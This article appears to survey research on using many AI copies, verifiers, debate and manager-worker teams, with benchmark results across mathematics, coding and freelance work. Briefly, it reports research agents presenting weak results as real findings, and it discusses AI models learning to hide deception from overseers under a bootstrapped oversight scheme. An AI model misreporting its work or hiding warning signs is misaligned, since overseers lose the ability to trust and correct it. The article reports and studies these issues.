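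Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026. Each task was a chain of 16 calculations with numbers of up to 16 digits, and Astra got about 5% of the steps wrong. Without any checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains. With a check every four steps, the interval given by the formula, it completed 99 of 100 new chains in about 25 attempts each, as predicted. A program made checking easier by combining the constants for each group of four steps in advance, which left a single calculation to verify. The error rate also varied sharply from step to step.

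They also gave Astra chains of 16 competition mathematics problems, where each answer fed into the next problem. When copies solved one problem at a time and a verifier checked each answer, all 70 chains were correct. When Astra answered a whole chain in a single reply, it got the final answer right on 65 of 70 and used less than half as much input text. The gap of five chains could be luck, and on a task of this length the strongest model loses little accuracy by answering everything at once.

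## Do AI reviewers and managers catch what AI workers miss?

The verifiers described so far accept, reject or score an attempt. Hierarchical review also gives copies the roles of editor, who says what is wrong with a draft, and manager, who decides who does which part of a job. In the cottage example, the cousin helps because the old letters contain something the relatives have forgotten. A cousin who only reread the six slips would just add a seventh opinion.

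Developers use three main arrangements, which differ in what the reviewer can see.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the reviewer has that the worker lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Revision loop | A copy writes a draft, the same copy or another criticises it, and the writer revises | A finished draft to read, and sometimes test results or sources |
| Manager and workers | One copy splits up the job, hands out the pieces and merges the results | The findings of every worker |
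| Debate | Several copies answer, read one another's answers and answer again | The other copies' answers and reasoning |

### What a second reader can add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument that passing messages between copies can't beat one copy that sees everything. It uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let C be everything a single copy sees, and M the messages a team writes from C. Anyone with C could write the same messages and make the same decision as a reader of M, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best possible decision from M.

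The argument assumes that the single copy makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook things in long or messy texts, so a good summary may help them more than the original.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar result for debate. If every copy starts with the same prompt, nothing they write to each other can add information about the answer. Debate may still help because a model rarely works out everything a prompt implies, and discussion is one way to use more computing on it. Only experiments can show whether debate works better than using the same computing to collect more votes.

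According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can do more than that if the copies hold different evidence, if an outside check shows which corrections are right, or if the copies come from different models that make different mistakes.

An outside check can replace many votes. If copies are right 55% of the time and a check is six times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, 88% of accepted answers are right. A majority vote would need about 137 independent copies to be right as often. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) recommends such checks over votes wherever they exist. Where they don't, it recommends asking an AI reviewer for a specific flaw or counterexample instead of a rating, because a bad answer is less likely to pass when the reviewer tries to refute it. Aksu tested the system only on simulated workers and checkers.

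### Revising a draft

Revision can make the work worse when the critic has nothing but the draft. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The model scored 64.3% in a single attempt. It scored lower in every configuration where it criticised and revised its own answers, despite using more computing.

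Suppose a round of revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A copy that is right half the time improves to 55%, but a copy that is right 90% of the time falls to 83%. Further rounds bring both towards 67%, where corrections and new mistakes cancel out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if each round corrects a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share d of right ones, the success rate moves towards r/(r + d). Revision therefore helps copies whose success rate is below that level and harms those above it. A copy that is right 90% of the time gains only if r is more than nine times d.

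With an outside check, revision can improve the work, because the writer can keep the old draft whenever a revision fails. If the check accepts 90% of good revisions and 10% of bad ones, the copy that is right 90% of the time improves to 90.9% after one round and approaches 95% after many. This is why revision works well in programming and formal proofs. Each time a copy runs the tests or reads an error message from Lean, it learns something it didn't know when it wrote the draft.

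Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose have no such check, but a developer can train a verifier for them. The best-known example is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. DeepSeek trained its verifier to find faults using proofs that human experts had graded. It then used the verifier's scores to train the proof-writer, which it also rewarded for judging its own proofs accurately.

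On the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 reviews in the first round. It revises the best proofs in response to the criticisms and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 reviews. The model reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The critic had the advantage of training that included expert judgements of what counts as a mistake. It can still pass a flawed proof if it never learned to spot that kind of flaw, and repeating the review 64 times is unlikely to help because every review shares the same blind spot.

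### Debate against plain voting

Early studies of debate usually compared a team of copies with a single attempt, which gave the team several times as much computing. Choi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in 2025, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives its averages over 14 pairings of a model and a test. One copy scored 67.0% and five copies that debated scored 71.5%, but a vote on the answers those five copies gave before the debate scored 74.7%. The debate used extra computing and lowered the score by about three points.

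Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in results from nine published studies. In 318 cases, the studies reported results for a team, a single attempt and a vote. The team beat the single attempt in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the vote. In a larger set of 474 comparisons with either a vote or a single copy on a matched budget, teams were ahead about a quarter of the time and scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't describe research on teams as a whole.

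In a separate experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 copies scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. With 250 questions, that difference in scores is not statistically significant. When each copy's messages were replaced with messages about a different question, the score was 55.0%, about four questions fewer, so the content of the messages made little difference.

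Debate had a large effect on how often the copies agreed. The debating copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent copies. This is a problem even where accuracy stays the same, because developers often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use, as methods for stopping a vote early do. Agreement is weaker evidence when the copies have read each other's answers, because they may all be repeating one mistake.

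Wunderlich and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about accuracy. At comparable estimated computing time, debate scored 70.0% on the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and voting scored 68.7%. Mixture-of-agents, a related method, scored highest at 71.4%. Several copies answer the question, then several more each read all the answers and write a new one. After a few such layers, a final copy merges the results. Unlike a vote, the final copy can prefer a well-argued minority answer.

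These differences are small, given that a score on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way. They also come from the best configuration the researchers tried for each method, and mixture-of-agents and debate had more settings to vary than voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting at equal cost on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A copy may need to be fairly capable to pick out the best of several arguments.

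Averages can also hide large effects in both directions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested open models under the same computing limit and found debate only slightly better than voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A developer would gain more by using debate only on the questions where it helps, if there were a way to recognise them in advance.

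A reviewer can also use fewer tokens by reading only the points where the copies' reasoning diverges. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), such a reviewer used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read everything.

### When each copy knows something different

Debate should work best when the copies hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task modelled on a puzzle psychologists use to study committees. Five copies had to choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts favouring the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts favouring the right one, so together they had enough evidence to choose correctly.

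| Method | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| One copy that saw all the facts | 92.5% |
| Five copies debating with partial facts | 18.2% |
| Vote of five copies with partial facts | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 copies with partial facts | 1.0% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |

Debate beat voting, as the theory predicts, but it still did worse than guessing and used about 30 times as many tokens as the single copy. In only 6% of the debates did all five copies mention all of their private facts. The copies also reinforced each other's wrong answers. When all five favoured the wrong candidate, a copy abandoned that choice only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the other four copies' messages came from unrelated debates.

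The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models may share facts more reliably. But splitting evidence among copies creates a new way to fail, so a developer should do it only when one copy can't handle all the evidence.

### Managers and workers

The most cited comparison of teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks that required many steps with software tools. Each team had the same total number of working steps as a single copy. These are the average success rates on five of the six:

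| Task | One copy | Manager and workers | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's research questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (hard-to-find facts on websites) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

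On the sixth set, which tests command-line work, adding a manager lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. Each model tried only 20 tasks from that set and 20 from SWE-bench Verified, so small differences on those two sets mean little.

The team's records explain the extremes. A financial question splits naturally, so one worker could read news and regulation, another company filings, and a third could look at operations. The manager then had evidence from all three, while a single copy ran out of steps before searching widely enough. In Minecraft, a single copy that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished. The manager sent one worker to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The job needed only three actions, but messages used up much of the budget.

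Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single copy that succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and the overhead of coordination stays the same. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since a debating team did slightly better on Workbench than a single copy that succeeded 62.9% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

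The comparison is also less equal than it sounds, because by the researchers' own measure, teams with a manager used nearly four times as many tokens as a single copy. None of the teams voted. In the "independent" arrangement, several copies worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them, so its poor results aren't evidence against voting.

The same arrangement is the source of the widely repeated claim that errors grow 17.2-fold among unsupervised copies but only 4.4-fold under a manager. Kim and colleagues derived these figures from the amount of text in the records, as estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The figures don't compare failure rates, which were 63% for unsupervised teams and 53% for single copies, a ratio of about 1.2. After the researchers accounted for other differences between arrangements, the error factor didn't help predict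 success.

### Later tests at equal budgets

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, compared six systems that design their own AI teams with a plain vote among five copies. The teams usually did worse, and the vote often cost less than a tenth as much. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open OpenAI model on science questions, hard mathematics, software issues and web research. The teams made significant gains only on the mathematics questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two strongest models. A vote among copies of GPT-5 also beat the most elaborate teams of GPT-4o with less than half the tokens, so organising copies into teams didn't make up for a weaker model.

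Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the roles in the teams duplicated one another and that many teams did little more than take a plain vote. The expert-designed team mentioned earlier, which sharply raised GPT-5's score, comes from the same study. Its task was to work out from long tables of share prices which of several investors would reach a profit target first or last. One copy turned the question into a structured form. An ordinary program then gave each investor to a separate pair of copies, one to find the relevant prices and the other to do the sums using only those prices. The program also compared the results. No copy had to read the whole table while calculating, and no AI manager had to coordinate the work.

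Tran and Kiela gave five kinds of team and a single copy the same budget of thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Averaged over four models and two tests, the single copy scored 41.8% with a budget of 1,000 tokens, while the teams scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, most of the teams caught up, but none overtook it. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, or when the researchers badly corrupted the source text. When they replaced 70% of it with random words, a chain of copies handling one step each did better than a single copy.

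On 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone was right on 389 and the chain on 337. Only the single copy was right on 124 questions, and in 23 of these the chain had written the correct answer in its notes but didn't submit it. Only the chain was right on another 72, so a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single copy. The chain was therefore more useful as a source of different attempts than as a replacement for the single copy.

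In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per copy was lowest in teams of about eight copies and rose in larger teams. The study did not measure whether the software worked.

Large engineering projects can support far more copies if the pieces are separate and the checks are good. In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. A reviewer can run both on the same input and check that the results match, and tests that use the program from the outside still work after its source code changes language. A team writing a new product has no old version to compare it with and must write many of its own tests.

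### Could copies with three months each check six months of work?

Some AI safety researchers hope that many short-lived copies could check work that none of them had time to do. In one proposal, developers would train an AI to match what a top human researcher can do in three months. Copies of it would build and test an AI that can do six months of work, copies of that AI would build and test one that can do twelve months, and so on up to decades. Each step is small, and the proposal's defenders think ten copies with three months each could tell whether another AI's six months of work was good enough.

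Critics reply that some work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the resulting limit on speed. If a share s of a job must happen in order and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n of the time one worker would need. Ten copies can therefore finish six months of work in three only if less than about 44% of it is sequential. If more than half is sequential, no number of copies can do it.

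Copies could also work one after another, each starting from the last one's notes. The work can then take as long as it needs, but the notes have to contain everything the next copy needs, and critics expect this to be impossible for many problems. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried roughly this with people some years ago, and by one critic's account it didn't work at all. Critics also argue that a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe.

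The proposal's main defender accepts that this particular scheme is probably inefficient, but says it was meant to show how trust could pass from one generation to the next, as long as no generation deceives the one before. The critics think the main difficulty is detecting that deception, because a developer who trains an AI until the warning signs disappear may only have taught it to hide them.

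The objection about sequence applies much more to reproducing work than to checking it. MAKER's copies had to make their million moves one after another, which takes weeks even at two seconds each. With the finished list of positions, a million copies could each check one move at the same time and finish in seconds, because each position only has to follow from the one before. A long formal proof can similarly be checked in pieces.

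Six months of research rarely leaves such a complete record. Ten reviewers could confirm every calculation in a project without noticing that it had pursued the wrong question since the second month, or that the researcher had dropped a better idea without writing it down. Spotting either problem may take as much understanding of the whole project as the researcher had. The copies that failed to pool their facts about the four candidates had a small version of this difficulty, although they had only as much computing as they could use in a short debate. Ten reviewers with three months each would have thirty months of labour to check six months of work, and none of the equal-budget experiments gives reviewers that advantage.

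## How reliable do many copies become on work with no cheap check?

Research projects and most paid work have no simple test that accepts or rejects the result. Few researchers have measured how reliable many copies become on such work. In most studies, a copy does a job once and people judge the result, which shows how often a single attempt is good enough. A few studies also show how well an AI checker picks out the good attempts. How much extra copies could help depends largely on those two rates.

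### What makes a check expensive

Checking can cost almost as much as doing the work, for reasons that often occur together:

- There may be no answer key. If a company asks which of three untried ways of training a model will work best, nobody has a list of correct answers to compare a report with.
- Only an expert may be able to judge the quality. An architect can see that a floor plan wouldn't work, but the client who ordered it often can't.
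- The result may arrive late. A consultant who promises to move a shop up the search rankings won't know for months whether the work succeeded.
- Nobody may have written down the requirements. The people who maintain a software project expect new code to follow its habits, and many of those habits exist only in their heads.

These obstacles rule out some ways of using many copies. Copies can't vote on floor plans, because no two plans will match. They can't retry until they succeed if each verdict takes half a year. Best-of-n and review are still possible, but both need a verifier that can judge the work.

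### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got expert verdicts on questions with no public answer by working with researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, credit for running experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

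They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed were close to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, and they presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for AI models unspent.

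The agents also had AI reviewers (another copy and some outside tools) and revised their papers dozens of times. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers seem to have worked, although a reviewer that rejected everything would also never have recommended acceptance. The agents lacked a better idea, and finding a fault doesn't necessarily provide one.

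Agents have done much better on AI research with a built-in score. Kirgis and colleagues list projects in which agents beat human experts at improving small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. In each case a program measured the result, so the agents could try many variations and keep the best. They had no such measure for judging which hypothesis was worth testing, or when to drop an approach and start again.

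Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Even so, an agent with a 30% chance of success in each run would fail all three runs about a third of the time, and nobody gave twenty copies the same question and picked the best paper.

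Picking the best paper would be hard in any case, because expert reviewers disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Conference acceptance is therefore poor evidence that an AI system is reliable. If a weak paper has a one in ten chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the others.

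### Answers to 700 open problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's list. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and its AI verifier filtered out some of them before any person read the rest. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

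| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

More than two thirds of the answers that passed the verifier and could be marked were fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved an unintended version of the problem, often a trivial one. Some problems were missing a condition because of copying errors, and the agent often misread technical terms because nobody had told it the website's conventions.

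If the agent had retried each problem until its verifier approved an answer, these figures suggest that at most about 6.5% of the approved answers would have solved the intended problem. The share would probably be lower, since the later approvals would come from the harder problems. The verifier spared people from reading 488 answers, but nobody graded those, so we don't know how many good ones it rejected, and we can't treat 13 out of 700 as the agent's success rate.

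The slowest step for the experts was checking whether a correct answer had already been published. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they searched further and asked specialists outside the team. They judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own. Models have become much stronger at mathematics since then, but better proofs don't reduce the work of searching the literature.

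*Bolzano* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which an AI system made 3,800 attempts on open problems without human guidance. It found a few hundred solutions, which the team sent to the researchers whose papers posed the problems. Some of them plan to include the results in revised versions, and four confirmed solutions concern papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The person who posed a problem can probably check a solution with the least effort, because they know what they meant and what others have published. But hundreds of people still have to do the checking, and sending out a few hundred solutions does not mean that all of them were confirmed.

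*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that mathematicians would still have to check the work of even a very reliable system. Suppose it writes 100 papers a day and 99 are completely correct. Readers can judge human papers by the author's record, but these 100 all come from the same source, so a mathematician has to be equally suspicious of each and check any result before building on it. The essay is right that copies of one model give the reader no hint about which paper to doubt. But it goes too far in concluding that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable, since mathematicians already rely on papers that sometimes contain mistakes.

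### Code that passes its tests

Tests can check software quickly, but they cover only part of what a project requires. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for issues from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

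The maintainers were an imperfect check, accepting only 68% of the 47 human-written fixes METR gave them that the projects had adopted. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

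Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5's fixes were noticeably worse in quality than those from the Claude models.

If tests are the only verifier, retrying produces more fixes that pass, but maintainers would reject about half of them. Suppose a model's fixes pass on 60% of issues and maintainers would accept half of those, or 30% of all issues. If retrying raises the pass rate to 80%, the acceptable share rises to at most 40%, and probably less, because Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass only after several attempts are more often wrong.

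METR gave each copy one attempt. Unlike a human contributor, a copy couldn't revise its work in response to the maintainers' comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems the maintainers complained about. Newer models may also do better.

### Agents that need help along the way

Some copies succeed only because a person steps in. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If that share held in October, when agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks, they completed at most about one in six without intervention. Not every intervention saves a failing task, though, since a researcher may step in because the goal has changed.

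An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. The success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they describe the work that was easiest to check.

OpenAI already runs many copies. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. This shows that many copies can be useful under supervision, but not how reliable they would be without it.

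### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can do jobs that clients have paid for. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In an analysis of failed projects, almost half had amateurish work and more than a third were incomplete.

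When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, which means it still failed on about five out of six.

The Center, which runs the test with Scale AI, also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge's pass mark until the judge agreed with people about four earlier agents, then used the judge on two newer models.

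| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the AI judge accepted | Most that could be good among those the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every good deliverable, so the true shares may be lower. The judge failed partly because inspecting this work means opening files in professional software, which AI agents still do badly. For example, one project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

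These figures allow a rough estimate of what retrying could achieve if Opus 4.8 attempted each project until the AI judge accepted a result. In the best case, the model has the same 8% chance on every project and the judge never rejects good work, so success rises to 44%. In the worst case, the model always succeeds on 8% of projects and never on the others, so success stays at 8% and the judge eventually accepts bad work on all the rest. The published results don't show where between 8% and 44% the actual rate would fall, and even at 44%, more than half of the clients would receive work they'd reject.

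It might be better to have the judge compare attempts with each other instead of using a pass mark. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but ranking models by their averages is easier than ranking ten attempts at one floor plan. The judge could also compare each deliverable with the professional's, which a real client wouldn't have.

The agents in the latest RLI tests had some help from extra copies. A critic inspected each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the worker revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety says this process improves results, but the new scores also reflect newer models, better tools and bigger budgets.

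GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has a similar problem with automatic grading. The Center notes that GDPval's AI grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and that OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for human experts.

Both tests also avoid some of the work that is hardest to check. The RLI leaves out jobs that need direct contact with the client or a long wait for results, such as search-engine work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI that scores higher on these tests to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

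### Sixteen attempts at a medical image

None of these studies had several copies do the same expert job separately, used a realistic method to choose one result, and then asked people to judge that result. The nearest evidence comes from tests that have an answer key but hide it from the selection method.

In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen family answer each question about medical images 16 times. They used the answer key only for scoring.

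| Test | Questions | At least one of 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 82.1% |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 61.5% |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 65.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 64.7% |

On three of the four tests, more than a third of the questions had no right answer among the 16, so no method of choosing among the answers could have succeeded on those questions. The questions in the last row have five options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. The copies' answers included it only 65% of the time, which means that on many questions they kept making the same mistakes.

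A stronger model would do better, and a question about an image is a much smaller task than a research project or a floor plan. But the result is a reason not to assume that weak selection is the only obstacle in expert work.

### Building the missing check

People built Lean and software tests, and they can build more checks, increasingly with help from AI copies.

AI systems have made the most progress on formal proofs, as the solved Erdős conjectures show, but a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026 and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. Lean could not detect that one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared on the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

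The formal statement can also be wrong. Aletheia correctly solved a version of problem 75 accurately copied from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, mainly used AI agents to write and review its Lean statements. It rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous question in logic, because that version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove.

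Some tests of AI on open problems avoid formal proofs by asking for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property. In one such set, mathematicians have to write a separate checking program for each of the 50 problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that most open problems can't take this form because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Formal proofs in Lean cover many more of them, but only where the necessary definitions are in Lean's library or short enough to add.

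Generated tests extend the same idea to software. Copies can write many more tests than people usually bother to, and the longer test set that Stroebl and colleagues used caught many faulty programs that had passed the original tests. In METR's study, maintainers complained about fixes that didn't work, broke other code or were badly written. More tests could catch the first two kinds, but hardly any of the third. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also found that tests taken from real software projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. A copy that writes tests from a vague request has to guess what the person wanted, and if it guesses wrong, every program that passes its tests will share the mistake.

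Some professional work can be set up so that a program checks the outcome. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* does this for 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, and the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. This is nearly three times the best RLI score, but the tasks differ and the models are newer, so the gap doesn't show how much an automatic check helps. Someone also had to decide in advance what counts as success on each task, and an employer with a new task has to do the same before copies can retry it.

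When no program can check the work, a rubric can split the judgement into criteria that an AI judge or a person scores one at a time. The method is already used for open-ended work: MLR-Bench, a research benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues describe, uses rubrics and AI reviewers to score papers on 201 topics. A rubric makes judges more consistent, but it misses any requirement that nobody thought to write down. The RLI results show that people also have to reset the judge's pass mark for each new model.

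Partial checks judge only parts of an answer. Zhang and colleagues break the 16 answers about a medical image into smaller claims, such as which organ the image shows or whether a particular finding is present. A larger model then checks a few of these claims against the image. Each check supports the answers that make the claim and counts against those that deny it, so the system uses its limited checks on claims where the leading answers disagree.

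In an ideal case, six yes-or-no claims combine into 64 possible answers, only one of which is right. Six reliable checks of the claims identify it, whereas checking whole answers one by one would take 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Real answers rarely divide so neatly into separate claims. In the experiments, partial checks corrected the answers to some questions that a vote had got wrong, but only where the checks were reliable and distinguished between the leading answers. Partial checks leave the rest of each answer unexamined, and they can't help when all 16 answers are wrong.

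Simulations can replace a slow or dangerous real test. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. In a simulator, copies can fail as often as the developer's budget allows, and a program can score every attempt.

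A simulator checks the work only against its own version of the world, so the company also tests models on real robot arms in its laboratory. Robots are relatively easy to simulate because engineers know the physics well. Testing the consultant's plan for the shop would require simulating how search engines and customers will behave over the next six months, and the plan is uncertain because nobody knows how they will respond.

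## What if a failed attempt cannot be undone?

Retrying makes up for unreliable copies only if a failed attempt wastes little more than computation. The six relatives can keep typing codes into the keypad until one works. If the lock jammed for good after one wrong code, they could try only one slip, and one chosen at random would open the door 40% of the time.

### One success or every success

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds (coverage, or pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all succeed (pass^k) is p^k. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so the two measures can give opposite impressions of the same system.

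| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 99.998% | 10% |
| 90% | over 99.999% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 92% |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for customer-facing agents, because customers expect the same service every time. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one success, but a bank needs every payment to be right.

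If a person reviews the work before it takes effect, a failed attempt can be discarded. A programmer who reads each suggested change before installing it loses only a few minutes to a bad one, whereas an agent that installs its own changes may break the product. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

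### What happens when agents repeat a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all k tries. It tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%.

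Models have improved since, but they are still inconsistent. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four recent models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half of the tasks, the agent worked with a simulated employee who supplied information, approved payments and changed instructions. These are the results for those 25 tasks:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
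|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok would be the best choice if one success were enough, and the worst if every attempt had to succeed. Each of the 25 tasks is worth four percentage points, so small differences mean little. GPT-6.1 Sol also did part of the grading, although Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 98.6% of its verdicts on whether an attempt fully succeeded.

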